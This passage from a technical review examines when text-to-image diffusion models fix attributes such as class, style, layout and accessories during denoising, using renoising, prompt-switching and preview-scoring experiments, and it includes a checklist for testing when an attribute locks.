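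TV(noisy brown cats, noisy cats) ≤ ε

TV(noisy cats, noisy non-cats) ≥ 1 − ε²

If both conditions hold at the chosen noise level, the distribution of the results is within ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2) of the distribution of cats, where W is the number of non-cats per cat in the model's output.

The theorem still assumes a perfect sampler, and there may be no noise level at which both conditions hold. It is also weak for rare categories, which often include unsafe content. If cats make up 1% of the output, W is 99 and the factor in brackets is 71, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.014. The guarantee is loose even for two equal Gaussians. With ε = 0.1 and ‖μ‖ = 4, the formulas of Li and colleagues give a window from σ ≈ 0.99 to σ ≈ 0.18, which covers almost the whole run.

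In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) found that a diffusion model can change an image's class while keeping some of its smaller parts. Their theoretical model represents images as strings of symbols built by random rules. A class expands into s parts, each part into s smaller parts, and so on, with m possible expansions for each symbol and v symbols in the alphabet. When s·m/v^(s−1) is below 1, so few combinations are valid that neighbouring parts can be used to correct each other's errors. The class then survives noise up to a sharp threshold, above which it is lost completely. Small parts have no such threshold and can survive a change of class, because each noisy symbol still carries some evidence about its original value after the evidence about the class has vanished.

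### Adding noise to a finished image and denoising it again

The same thought experiment works as a laboratory procedure, which needs no knowledge of the distances between classes:

1. Generate a set of images from one prompt and record the attribute of interest in each.
2. Choose a noise level σ and mix each image, or its latent, with newly drawn noise in the usual proportions.
3. Denoise from there with the same prompt, several times per image with different noise.
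4. Record how often the attribute comes out as it was, and repeat at other values of σ.

Agreement close to 100% means that fresh noise almost never changes the attribute, while agreement at chance means that generation has not yet begun to determine it. The chance level depends on how common each outcome is. If nine images in ten show a man, for example, two unrelated images agree 82% of the time.

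With a perfect stochastic sampler, this experiment gives the same average agreement as cloning, but a deterministic sampler gives different numbers. In the two-cloud example, a deterministic run always finishes on the side of the boundary where it starts, which raises agreement at the centre of the window from 78% to 84%.

Sclocchi and colleagues ran the experiment on 10,000 images with an unconditional ImageNet model at 256×256 pixels. They compared how an image classifier represented each result and its original. The classifier's early layers respond to local features, and its last layer identifies the class. Similarity in the last layer dropped sharply about halfway through the noising process, while similarity in the early layers changed smoothly. After the drop, the early layers were the most similar. In one example, a leopard became a wolf with much the same eyes, nose and ears. An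 earlier experiment on faces had suggested that only large-scale features survive heavy noise.

A follow-up by Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024), examined which blocks of an image change together. The theory predicts that these blocks are largest at the class transition, where a change high in the tree alters everything that depends on it. Measurements on image patches agreed qualitatively. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) puts the peak in block size at 60–70% of the noising time, based on 344 images with 128 runs each.

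For text-to-image models, the most direct evidence comes from Li and Chen's tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used 250 pictures of cars from one prompt and 200 portraits of laboratory technicians from another, and labeled each image with the best match according to CLIP. The values of σ below assume Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, which starts at about 0.94 instead of 1.

| Attribute | Noising steps over which agreement fell | Approximate σ | Generation completed |
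|---|---|---|---|
| Background of the car | 480–490 of 500 | 0.92–0.93 | 2–4% |
| Size of the car | 470–490 of 500 | 0.91–0.93 | 2–6% |
| Colour intensity of the car | 450–470 of 500 | 0.89–0.91 | 6–10% |
| Gender of the technician | 80–84 of 100 | 0.84–0.86 | 16–20% |

Agreement on gender fell from over 80% to about 50% within four steps, which is a clear window. The other windows are less clear, since agreement fell by 25% on the background and 15% on size, and fell more gradually on colour. Each subject had one prompt and a forced choice between two or three labels, so these results are better taken as examples than as fixed properties of the model.

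The estimated time of commitment can depend heavily on how similarity is measured. In *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap*, Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of trajectories on DiT-XL/2, an ImageNet model that receives a class label. The two runs in each pair influenced each other up to a chosen step and then finished separately. When similarity was measured with a classifier's features, the midpoint of commitment came between steps 44 and 64 of 100, depending on the strength of the coupling, or σ ≈ 0.83 to 0.62 on the model's usual schedule. These estimates were very uncertain, with 32 pairs per setting and a 95% interval for the weakest coupling that ran from step 50 to step 97. When the team compared pixels instead, coarse structure settled about 40 steps before fine detail at all but the weakest couplings. Both runs had the same class label, so these times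 concern variation within a class. Most choices in a text-to-image model are also of this kind, because the prompt has already named the subject.

Ambrogioni (2026), in *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*, looked for the loss of balance inside a trained network, the ImageNet model EDM2. A convolutional network applies the same local rule everywhere in the image, so in theory a range of long waves becomes unstable, rather than the direction from one training image to another. Ambrogioni measured how strongly the denoising process resists small wave-shaped disturbances of different wavelengths. Around one noise level, resistance to the long waves weakened markedly and the distance over which parts of the image were correlated began to grow rapidly.

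To test whether this noise level matters for the result, Ambrogioni applied classifier-free guidance only in a short pulse, either at that level or at a random one. For almost all of the ten classes, with 40 images per condition, a classifier matched the images from the well-timed pulse more strongly to the intended class. But the random pulses may have been a weak comparison. Their times were uniform in EDM2's own noise scale, where the noise is added to an image of fixed strength. If they covered the model's default range, which extends to 80, about nine in ten fell above σ = 0.89, where there is little image to guide. Ambrogioni also cautions that latent models such as Stable Diffusion may behave differently.

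### Why the theory rarely gives a step number

Calculating when a model fixes whether a figure is clothed requires the distance between clothed and unclothed figures in its latent space and the spread within each group. Both depend on the prompt, the autoencoder and the size of the figure in the frame. The formula ½ log Λ avoids the need for these measurements only if the attribute is the main way in which the images differ. For a portrait prompt, the largest variation might be the brightness of the background, and the formula would then give the time at which that brightness is fixed. Some attributes don't form separate groups. As Li and Chen point out, an orange car should turn red or yellow at a lower noise level than it turns purple, and their theorem does not cover such gradual changes.

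Guidance adds a further difficulty because a guided sampler no longer draws from the distribution that the theorems assume. Suppose an attribute appears in half of a model's images overall and in 90% of those for a certain prompt. A guidance strength of 7.5 raises the ratio between the prompted and unprompted densities to the power 7.5, which would change the attribute's odds among finished images from 9 to 1 to about 14 million to 1. Real guided samplers do not reproduce this distribution exactly, but the prompt can sway the outcome while the evidence in the state is still weak, and the outcome may be fixed before the unguided window begins.

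Times reported as fractions of the noising process also need to be converted to σ, because the halfway point is σ ≈ 0.77 on the common linear schedule but σ ≈ 0.50 on the cosine schedule.

A usable step number therefore has to come from an experiment on the model itself, with the prompt, guidance strength and sampler it will use. Renoising can show the step after which fresh noise no longer changes the outcome. Because it keeps the prompt the same, it cannot show whether a different prompt could still change the outcome.

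## Finding when an attribute locks by changing the prompt midway

An experimenter can test whether a new prompt can still change an image by switching prompts partway through the run. *eDiff-I* (2022) reported an early test. Switching in the last 7% of denoising left the image unchanged, while switching in the first 40% changed it completely. Those figures are for replacing the whole prompt. Finding when a single attribute locks requires two prompts that differ only in that attribute, with the test repeated from many starting noises.

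### Prompt-Conditioned Intervention

Sammani and colleagues made this into a general procedure called Prompt-Conditioned Intervention, or PCI:

1. Write a neutral base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and a concept prompt that adds one thing, such as "a realistic photo of an old person".
2. Discard every initial noise that already produces the concept from the base prompt. If too few noises remain, also use the concept as a negative prompt, which turns guidance against it, and filter again.
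3. For each remaining noise, follow the base prompt up to a chosen step and the concept prompt from there to the end. Repeat this for every step of the run.
4. Show each finished image to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, and ask a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a cat in the image?"
5. For each switching step, calculate the share of images that get a yes.

The shares form an insertion curve, high for early switches and low for late ones. Sammani and colleagues summarise each curve by the last point at which success is at least 70%, which they treat as reliable, and the last point at which it is at least 50%.

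The PCI experiments used five models, SD 2.1, SDXL, PixArt-α, SD 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Each description combines a concept with one of its eight contexts, such as a river in a street. With 100 starting noises and a switch at each of 50 steps, one description requires 5,000 finished images. The curves kept their shape with three other judges and with reworded prompts, but these checks all used SD 2.1 and only a few categories.

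A success rate of 50% measured on 100 images has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. For accessories on SD 2.1, the success rate falls from 70% to 50% over about six of the 50 steps, so the estimated step where it crosses 50% for a single description could easily be off by three.

The filtering in step 2 may also shift the curve. If most landscapes contain mountains, the noises that pass the filter are the unusual ones that produce landscapes without them, and changing the prompt midway may be less likely to add a mountain to these images than to typical ones.

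### Which attributes lock first

Style, time of day, weather, season and colour locked earliest on all five models, and their curves fell most steeply. Age and gender locked around the middle of the run. Ethnicity locked later than age and gender on SD 2.1 and SDXL. Accessories usually locked last among the human attributes tested.

Sammani and colleagues give their crossings as τ, the timestep divided by 1,000, which falls from 1 to 0 during generation. Their appendix describes evenly spaced timesteps, so τ is the fraction of the run remaining, and a large τ means an attribute locks early. Because τ is not the noise level, the table converts the crossings for accessories, using the standard noise schedule for SD 2.1 and SDXL and a shift of 3 for SD 3.5.

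| Model | Success level | τ | Steps completed | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 | 70% | 0.58 | 42% | 0.68 |
| SD 2.1 | 50% | 0.46 | 54% | 0.59 |
| SDXL | 70% | 0.53 | 47% | 0.64 |
| SDXL | 50% | 0.41 | 59% | 0.55 |
| SD 3.5 | 70% | 0.62 | 38% | 0.83 |
| SD 3.5 | 50% | 0.53 | 47% | 0.77 |

These are averages over descriptions, and the 70% average excludes any description that never reaches 70%, so it can leave out hard concepts. Even switching the prompt at the very start produced "art" or "creative" in only about 80% of images, so 70% is close to the best possible result for those descriptions.

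### Differences between model families

The curves fell more sharply on SD 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, both rectified-flow models (a type of flow-matching model), than on the three older diffusion models. In many categories they also fell earlier. On SD 3.5, the curve for physical traits crossed 50% after 31% of the steps. The curve for accessories crossed after 47%, later than for most human attributes on that model.

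In the table, accessories lock earlier in SD 3.5's run than in SD 2.1's. The gap is even wider in σ than in steps, because SD 3.5 spends more of its steps at high noise. If accessories locked at the same σ on every model, they would lock later in SD 3.5's run than in SD 2.1's.

This depends on reading τ as the appendix defines it. Standard software for SD 3.5 labels each step with 1,000 times its shifted noise level. If the published τ came from those labels, the 50% crossing for accessories would be at σ = 0.53, after 73% of the steps, and SD 3.5 would lock accessories later than SD 2.1 does. The even spacing in the appendix makes this less likely, but anyone reusing the numbers should check the code.

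The comparison also can't show why rectified-flow models behave differently. The network architecture alone probably doesn't explain it, because PixArt-α is a transformer, like SD 3.5 and FLUX, but behaved more like the older models. The families also differ in training data, text encoders and samplers.

How long a model appears to need its prompt can depend heavily on the sampler. Yi and colleagues also ran their prompt-removal test on PixArt-α, dropping the prompt for the last 60% of the steps. With a 50-step deterministic sampler, CLIPScore fell from 28.2 to 19.6 on PixArt-α, but only from 31.0 to 30.5 on SD 1.5. With DPM-Solver, a faster sampler, the score on PixArt-α fell only from 30.7 to 29.4. Most of the apparent difference between the models therefore came from the sampler, although PixArt-α still needed the prompt somewhat longer than SD 1.5.

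Yi and colleagues also found that the first few steps can be enough to convey the main content. They took pairs of prompts and replaced only the token that marks the end of one prompt with the end token from the other. In these models, that token carries a summary of the whole prompt. The images mostly followed the prompt that the end token came from. Using the replacement token for just the first few steps worked nearly as well as using it throughout.

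### Earlier studies, and the disagreement over colour and style

In *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patashnik, Garibi and colleagues (2023) divided a Stable Diffusion run into three intervals and used a different word in the prompt for each. When the prompt began with balls on a street, then changed to mugs and finally to metals, the run produced metallic mugs where the balls would have been. They concluded that the first interval sets the layout, the second the shapes and the third the fine detail.

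The layout result has a weakness. In the attention layers, where the prompt influences the image, "keys" help decide where each word acts and "values" carry what it contributes. Patashnik and colleagues changed the word only in the values and kept the original word in the keys for the entire run. The mugs may have stayed in the balls' places partly because the keys never changed.

Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth Multiple Words*, varied the prompt across the network's layers as well as over time. They grouped the 16 layers of Stable Diffusion that receive the prompt into coarse, moderate and fine, divided the run into four stages, and gave different groups and stages conflicting prompts. In one run, the prompts included four colours (red, white, blue and green), three animals, two poses and two styles, and the result was a red standing cat in the style of an oil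 painting. The team inferred which layers and stages controlled each attribute by checking where they had supplied each of these words. Layout came from the coarse layers in the first 20% of the steps, and colour and style came from the moderate layers in the first 40%. The last 20% had no effect on any of the four attributes they studied.

A prompt can also be an image. In *Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement*, Dong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) switched on IP-Adapter, an add-on that feeds features of a reference image to the model, for only part of the run.

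| Attribute | Agarwal and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Sammani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | first 20% | first 30% | not tested separately |
| Colour | first 40% | first 30% | among the earliest |
| Style | first 40% | middle | among the earliest |
| Object or content | 20–80% | middle | depends on the context |
| Texture and fine detail | not tested separately | last 30% | not tested separately |

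The studies use "colour" for different things. Dong and colleagues mean the palette of a whole reference picture, Agarwal and colleagues mean the colour of a cat, and Sammani and colleagues mean the colour of a table, although they list it among the global properties of a scene. A palette covers large areas and could be fixed along with the layout, while the colour of one object may remain changeable a little longer. The metallic mugs also suggest that a surface can change late if the new word adds a sheen. Agarwal and colleagues tried a harder change by asking for white after the cat had already formed in red.

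The results for style conflict less than they seem to, because Dong and colleagues measured how much a limited period contributes, whereas PCI finds the latest point at which switching to a new prompt still works. If style forms mainly in the middle of the run, a new style has to be in the prompt before then, and PCI will show style locking early. For a bowl of fruit on SDXL, inserting a style stopped working altogether about halfway through, which fits both results. For a kitchen interior, a style could still be inserted later than that.

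Timing also differs between styles. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), an audit that tried to revive concepts erased from models, found that intervening in the second half of the run usually brought Seurat's style back more strongly than intervening in the first half. Most concepts showed the opposite pattern. Seurat painted in small dots, so his style depends on fine texture more than most do.

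### What a failed insertion means

A late insertion can fail because the state already rules the concept out, or because the concept could still appear but needs more steps than remain. An ordinary PCI curve cannot distinguish between the two, because a later switch always leaves the new prompt fewer steps to act. The difference matters for finding which steps determined the outcome, but not for finding the last useful moment to change a prompt.

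One result from Sammani and colleagues suggests that a failed insertion does not always mean the concept was no longer possible from that state. On SD 2.1, they compared switching to a prompt that adds "female" with switching to one that adds both "female" and "sketch". The base prompt is the same until the switch, so the states are too. Yet "female" could be inserted substantially later when "sketch" was added with it, which could not have happened if a woman was already impossible from that state. This was only one pair, and the judge may detect a woman more readily in a sketch than in a photograph. For most other pairs, the joint curves were close to the separate ones.

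Unusual combinations, which tended to lock earlier, are further evidence. In a living room, a horse has to be added to the prompt earlier than a cat, but a horse is also much bigger, so this comparison alone doesn't show that rarity is the reason. Comparing the same garment in different settings is a fairer test. Medical scrubs locked earlier on a street than in a hospital, while a suit locked earlier in a hospital than on a street. Babies had to be added earlier at a bus stop than at a playground, while teenagers had to be added earlier at a playground.

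When the setting is a street, the new prompt probably needs more steps to produce scrubs because it has to overcome stronger expectations, not because scrubs were ruled out earlier. Training data rarely pairs a caption that mentions a horse with a picture of a living room without one. A late switch creates the same mismatch, and the network's output then mostly follows the picture.

In *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) began generating a desert with FLUX.1-dev, then added a snowman to the prompt partway through. Adding it at step 5 of 50 produced a smaller snowman than adding it earlier, because the desert had already taken up most of the frame.

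A placeholder can avoid this problem. When Huberman and colleagues asked for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the model produced night and a moon. Starting with a dog and a bird and later switching to the full prompt gave a wolf and a bat in daylight. Starting with an animal that doesn't fly produced a sitting wolf with bat wings. The bird had left room in the sky for a bat, and the kind of flying animal could still change. Without a placeholder, inserting "bat" midway works only if there is still room for one and the animal's identity can still change, so the test shows only the earlier of the two deadlines.

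A shortage of steps cannot be the whole explanation either. In *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026) studied models that edit a source image according to an instruction. For part of each run, they removed the source image and replaced the instruction with a caption of the desired result, then restored both. They could vary the timing and length of this change separately, and when they held the length constant, the effect faded as they moved the change towards the end of the run. A six-step change therefore has more effect early in the run than late, at least for this kind of input.

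Measurements inside the network also show that a word's influence changes during generation. *ConceptWeaver* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) removed one concept at a time from the prompt of Wan2.2, a flow-matching model, and calculated how much the predicted velocity changed at each step. "Riding a bike" had the most influence from the early to the middle steps. The influence of "glasses" was weak and diffuse at first, peaked sharply in the middle of the run and then faded. This roughly matches the late locking of accessories in PCI. But "glasses" was in the prompt from the start, so its influence may have faded because the glasses had already formed. The measurement doesn't show that adding the word after its influence faded would fail.

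Late switches can also produce hybrids of the two prompts, which a yes-or-no judge must still count as either successes or failures. In *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025) switched prompts mid-run on SD 1.4 to make hybrids deliberately, such as a lion's shape with a cat's details. The best switching point depended on how similar the two prompts' images were, and very late switches sometimes gave flat, cartoon-like pictures without fine detail.

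### Why removal needs its own test

Sammani and colleagues also ran the procedure in reverse, starting with the concept prompt and switching to the base prompt. They call this measure Concept Deletion Success, although a high value means the concept survived. On SD 2.1 and SDXL, removal generally stopped working considerably earlier in the run than insertion did, but the timing varied with the concept and the prompt. They considered these curves less stable and harder to interpret, and based their main results on insertion.

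They give two reasons. First, the concept prompt has guided the image from the first step, so the image has already moved far toward showing the concept when the prompt changes. Second, switching away from a concept does different things for different concepts. Switching from night to morning replaces one state with another, while switching from "a person with glasses" to "a person" only stops asking for glasses. Insertion avoids this second problem because the new prompt names the concept.

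Negative prompts do push against a concept, but their effect also depends on timing. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied them on Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps. In one example, "glasses" in the ordinary prompt acted on the woman's face within the first four steps, but as a negative prompt it did not act on the face until the eighth. A negative prompt can't remove an object until the object has begun to form. Deleting an object took about ten steps of negative prompting when it started at the first step, but only about four when it started at the sixth. Removal no longer worked after step 11, which is 37% of the way through and well before the point at which accessories became hard to insert on the closely related SD 2.1.

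Applying a negative prompt too early can even have the opposite effect. When Ban and colleagues used "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps, glasses appeared in an image that would not otherwise have had any. They explain that subtracting an object's shape from a plain background leaves a pattern there, just as adding it does, and the network then develops that pattern into an object. This is also a reason for caution about PCI's filtering, which sometimes uses a negative prompt to keep the concept out of the base image. In those runs, the negative prompt has already influenced the state before the switch, so the curve partly reflects recovery from that influence.

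For harmful content, the relevant direction is usually removal, because the user's prompt has asked for the content from the first step. An insertion curve could overstate how late an intervention can still work. For nudity, switching to a prompt that specifies clothing is a stronger test than switching to a neutral one. The 50% crossing is of little use for designing a safeguard, because intervening at that point would leave half of the harmful images harmful.

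### A checklist for testing a new attribute

1. **Prompts.** Write two prompts that differ only in the attribute, and several rewordings of each. If a switch has to change two inputs, test them separately as well, as Troeshestova and colleagues did with the source image and the text.
2. **Judge.** Compare the vision-language model's answers with human labels before relying on them. Include images from late switches, where small, blurred and hybrid results are common.
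3. **Starting noises.** Use about 100 and record how many the filter removes. Avoid negative prompts at this stage if possible, and otherwise report those runs separately.
4. **Settings.** Match the application's settings, including the number of steps and the image size, and record σ at every switch.
5. **Controls.** Run the base prompt and the new prompt from start to finish. If the new prompt succeeds only 80% of the time even from the first step, compare the curve with 80%.
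6. **Switching points.** Begin with about ten, spread over the run, and add more where success falls. Show the whole curve with its error margins, and say how each crossing is defined.
7. **Contexts.** Repeat the test in at least one setting where the attribute is common and one where it is rare. The earlier deadline is the safer one to plan with.
8. **Failed insertions.** Repeat them with a placeholder in the base prompt. Then divide the remaining noise levels into more steps: if success rises, a shortage of steps was part of the problem.
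9. **Side effects.** Measure how much the rest of the image changes. In Sammani and colleagues's editing tests, CLIP similarity to the original image was 0.93 for switches at the 30% success point but only 0.77 at the 90% point, which comes earlier in the run.
10. **Removal.** Test it separately, starting with the unwanted content and switching to the exact prompt that the application would use. Set the acceptable failure rate first: to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of images keep the content, about 300 runs without a single failure are necessary.

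## Judging an image from its unfinished predictions

Testing one attribute by switching prompts takes thousands of finished images. A method that needs less computation is to decode the clean-image prediction at each step of an ordinary run, score it, and see when the score settles. But the score depends both on how much of the outcome is already decided and on how much of it is visible in the prediction so far. Separating the two requires an exact definition of what the score should estimate.

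### The expected final score

Let x_t be the state with t steps left, so x_T is the initial noise and x_0 the finished image, and let R(x_0) be the image's score. The expected final score is

V_t = E[R(x_0) | x_t]

This is the average score over all the ways a stochastic sampler could finish the run from x_t. If R is 1 for a picture with the right number of cups and 0 for any other, V_t is the probability that the run will end with the right number.

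V_t already averages over everything the next step could do. The change D_t = V_(t−1) − V_t therefore averages zero from any state. The changes are also uncorrelated, because a later change averages zero whatever the earlier ones were. Variances of uncorrelated quantities add, so for a single prompt

Var(R) = Var(V_T) + E[D_T²] + E[D_(T−1)²] + … + E[D_1²]

The first term is the share of the variance fixed by the initial noise, and each other term is the share fixed at one step. The equation holds for any score and any guidance strength, since V_t is defined for whatever sampler is in use. With a deterministic sampler, every step's term is zero and the initial noise accounts for all the variance.

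In this example with invented numbers, half of the runs for a prompt produce the right number of cups, so Var(R) is 0.25. The sampler takes three steps, and all branches in the table are equally likely unless marked otherwise.

| Stage | What happens to the expected final score | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial noise | starts at 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.04 | 16% |
| Step 1 | 0.7 becomes 1.0 or 0.4; 0.3 becomes 0.6 or 0.0 | 0.09 | 36% |
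| Step 2 | 0.4 and 0.6 become 1 or 0, with probabilities that keep the average | 0.12 | 48% |
| Step 3 | no change; only the glaze on the cups gets sharper | 0.00 | 0% |

One can estimate V_t for a real model by saving the state, completing the generation from it several times with fresh noise, and averaging the scores. This is slow and imprecise. For a pass-or-fail score with V_t = 0.5, the standard error is still 0.125 after 16 completions.

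The variance split needs much less precision. It can be estimated by completing each saved state twice, independently. The two scores share only their expected value V_t, so their covariance over many runs of the prompt equals Var(V_t). Subtracting the covariance at one step from the covariance at the next gives the share of the variance due to the step between them. This is the cloning experiment of Biroli and colleagues with a score in place of a class. The original run supplies one completion. Generating the second from every state of a 40-step run takes 820 network evaluations, about as many as 20 ordinary images, but testing only every fifth state takes 180.

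### A direct test on compositional prompts

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Keystone*, ran a similar experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO's stochastic sampler, set to 10 steps. They made six copies of the state before one step, gave each copy different noise at that step, and used identical noise for all the remaining steps. They then counted how many of 40 such groups contained both images that passed GenEval and images that failed. New noise at either of the first two steps produced these mixed results far more often than new noise at steps 4 to 7. With the model's usual schedule shift of 3, the first two steps take σ from 1 to 0.92.

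These frequencies differ from the shares in the equation above because all six copies received the same later noise, so the test also counts effects that would average out over different continuations. Flow-GRPO's sampler also adds the most noise near the start, so the early steps may have mattered more partly because the disturbance was larger.

A second experiment shows the size of the effect more clearly. On Sana-0.6B, a small flow-matching model, six candidates shared the first two of 20 steps and differed only in the noise added at the third. A single candidate passed GenEval's counting and two-object checks 68.1% of the time, but at least one of the six passed in 84.2% of the groups. At least 19% of the groups must therefore have contained both passes and failures, and in those groups the noise added at the third step determined whether an image passed.

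### Why the preview's score rises

The cheap method replaces V_t with R(x̂_0), the score of the clean-image prediction. Savani and colleagues' step-by-step scores are of this kind.

The expected final score, V_t, has the same average at every step because its changes average zero. If the average preview score over many runs climbs from 0.2 to 0.5, the whole rise comes from previews becoming easier to score. In a single run, a rise in the preview score combines this effect with any real change in V_t.

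Early scores are low partly because a preview averages the possible finished images, and the score of that average differs from the average of their scores. For example, a preview with two faint dogs may fail a test for one dog that every possible finished image would pass. Reward models are also trained on finished images, which are rarely as blurred as an early preview. Safety classifiers can have the same problem.

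The sharpening is related to the choices, since the two faint dogs become one once the position is settled. But previews also sharpen under a deterministic sampler, where the initial noise has already determined the final image. A rising score alone is therefore not enough to tell when a choice was made.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also describes one-step predictions as often inaccurate at high noise. Its method adds known noise to a finished image and then reconstructs it. This gives a training program a clean picture to score, but it cannot forecast how an unfinished run will end. Savani and colleagues can make that forecast by denoising the saved state over several deterministic steps and scoring the result. This removes most of the blur but requires extra evaluations. If the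 sampler is stochastic, however, the score is for only one possible ending and may be far from the average over all of them.

### Errors that change the ranking

Blur lowers some candidates' scores more than others, so it can affect which one is chosen. Yu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*, found that standard reward models rank previews that look like cartoons above those that would have become more detailed pictures, because simple shapes with strong edges look finished early. The paper's examples from FLUX.1-dev show such mistakes even after 60% of the denoising.

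They fine-tuned the reward models to predict the finished image's score from the preview, using 5,000 prompts with four runs each. Training began with nearly clean previews and gradually moved to noisier ones. Because the training penalised squared error, the fine-tuned model estimates the average final score among runs with similar previews, which is the closest estimate of V_t possible from the preview alone. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) instead trains a reward model on the noisy latents, so it needs no preview. That model's accuracy varied with the noise level and the data set.

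Fan and colleagues showed how much the choice of scorer matters. They took pairs of images for the same prompt, one that passed GenEval and one that failed, and measured how often each scorer preferred the one that passed. Guessing would give 50%. The previews come from step 8 of 40, or σ ≈ 0.92.

| Scorer | Counting: preview | Counting: finished | Position: preview | Position: finished | Colours: preview | Colours: finished |
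|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 52% | 72% | 57% | 66% | 52% | 63% |
| HPSv2.1 | 66% | 77% | 52% | 52% | 50% | 64% |
| VQAScore | 74% | 82% | 57% | 79% | 56% | 64% |
| Keystone | 86% | 93% | 87% | 97% | 62% | 68% |

VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers yes when asked whether the image shows the prompt. Keystone asks a similar model separate questions, such as "Are there exactly four bananas?", and keeps the lowest score. Keystone's results show that the preview at step 8 already contains most of the information about the number of objects, whereas ImageReward's results alone would lead one to conclude that the number is still undecided.

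The choice of model mattered more than the use of separate questions. With a single question about the whole prompt, the model ranked 67% of step-8 pairs correctly on the official test prompts, averaged over categories. The full set of questions reached 70%, and the two reward models reached 56–57%. The comparison somewhat favours Keystone, because its questions follow GenEval's rules and its position score applies GenEval's formula. On GenAI-Bench, which scores images differently, Keystone's advantage in selecting images shrank to about one percentage point.

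### Where the similarity curve bends

In *CAST* (September 2026), Yu and Lu measured the CLIP similarity between the preview and the prompt at every step to find when large models settle an image's layout. The average similarity rose steeply and then levelled off, and they took the point of greatest curvature as the time when the main structure is established. This point came after about 11% of denoising in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev.

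Decoded previews at those points show the main layout, so the method finds when CLIP and a human viewer can recognise it. The layout may have been fixed earlier, or a new prompt may have been able to change it until later, which the experiment did not test.

The exact percentages depend on the units as well. Yu and Lu define the curvature of the similarity curve s as

κ = |s″| / (1 + s′²)^(3/2)

Rescaling the similarities moves the point where κ is greatest. For an invented curve s = 0.2(1 − e^(−20τ)), where τ is the fraction of denoising completed, κ peaks at 9%. Multiplying the similarities by 100, as is common for CLIP scores, moves the peak to 32%. The percentages are also hard to compare between models. With a shift of 3, the 11% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large corresponds to σ ≈ 0.96, but the schedules of FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image depend on image size, so a later percentage on those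 models need not mean a lower noise level.

A single curve also hides differences between types of fact. Yu and Lu recorded activity in FLUX.2-dev's attention heads at steps 3, 7, 14 and 21, using 64 images for each of ten difficult prompts, and compared images that showed a particular fact correctly with those that did not. The difference in activity was greatest at step 3 for spatial relations and at step 7 for counts. For attributes, it became widespread from step 7 onwards. If these runs had 50 steps, like the paper's others, the differences for relations and counts were greatest before the bend at 21%. Yu and Lu sampled only four steps, so the true peaks could lie between them.

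The choice of score matters even for finished images. Yu and Lu compared PickScore with GenEval 2, a harder successor to GenEval that checks three to ten facts from each prompt separately. On 307,772 images from four models, the two scores ranked pairs of images for the same prompt in the same order only 52.5–56.7% of the time, barely more than chance. So the step at which PickScore settles is poor evidence of when the objects and their arrangement settle.

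CAST is mainly a reinforcement-learning method, and it uses the bend to decide where to add exploratory noise. On FLUX.2-dev, each run adds noise at two consecutive steps among the first 11 of 50. On the 50 hardest prompts, CAST's improvement over the original model was 1.93 times that of Flow-GRPO with the same kind of reward on FLUX.2-dev, and 3.07 times on Qwen-Image-2512. These gains do not test whether the bend is the right place to intervene, because the Flow-GRPO runs and every variant in the ablation used the same window of steps, and no run moved the window later or removed it. The ablation tested scoring each fact separately and directing each score to the relevant part of the image, which together raised GenEval 2 from 84.54 to 85.95.

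### Reading the layout from inside the network

The network's internal activations can contain information that its preview does not show. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) extracts some of this information from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few features in a large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable things, such as dogs or sand.

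The team trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step run. They labelled a feature with an object's name if the places where it was active matched that object's outline in finished images. For 5,000 new prompts, they then used the active features to predict where each object named in the prompt would appear.

At the first step, when the preview showed nothing recognisable, the predicted regions had an average intersection over union of about 0.26 with the real ones. This is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. By the middle of the run, at σ ≈ 0.62, accuracy had nearly stopped improving.

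Some of the 0.26 must reflect common patterns of composition, as in Ban and colleagues' test with shuffled labels, since skies are usually at the top whatever the noise. Still, the result suggests that a layout can exist before the preview is recognisable.

Tinaz and colleagues also changed the features during generation. In the first 40% of the run, strengthening the features for a bee, book or dog in one quarter of the image and suppressing them elsewhere moved the object there. Between 40% and 80%, the same change no longer moved objects, but it could still alter those already in place. In one picture, it turned a teacup into a book.

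Style behaved differently. Strengthening a "cartoon" feature early in the run rearranged the picture without making it a cartoon. In the middle, the same edit changed the style and kept the layout, and in the last fifth it changed only minor textures. This fits the idea that style forms mainly in the middle, even if the prompt has to include it earlier. However, the main tests covered only three objects and three styles. The model's skip connections also let information bypass the edited layer, so a failed edit is weak evidence that a choice was already fixed.

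### Ranking candidates before they are finished

Early predictions have an immediate use in search. A program starts many candidates for one prompt, scores their previews and finishes only the most promising. How well this can work depends on V_t. Under a stochastic sampler, no score computed from x_t can have a correlation with the final score above

√(Var(V_t)/Var(R))

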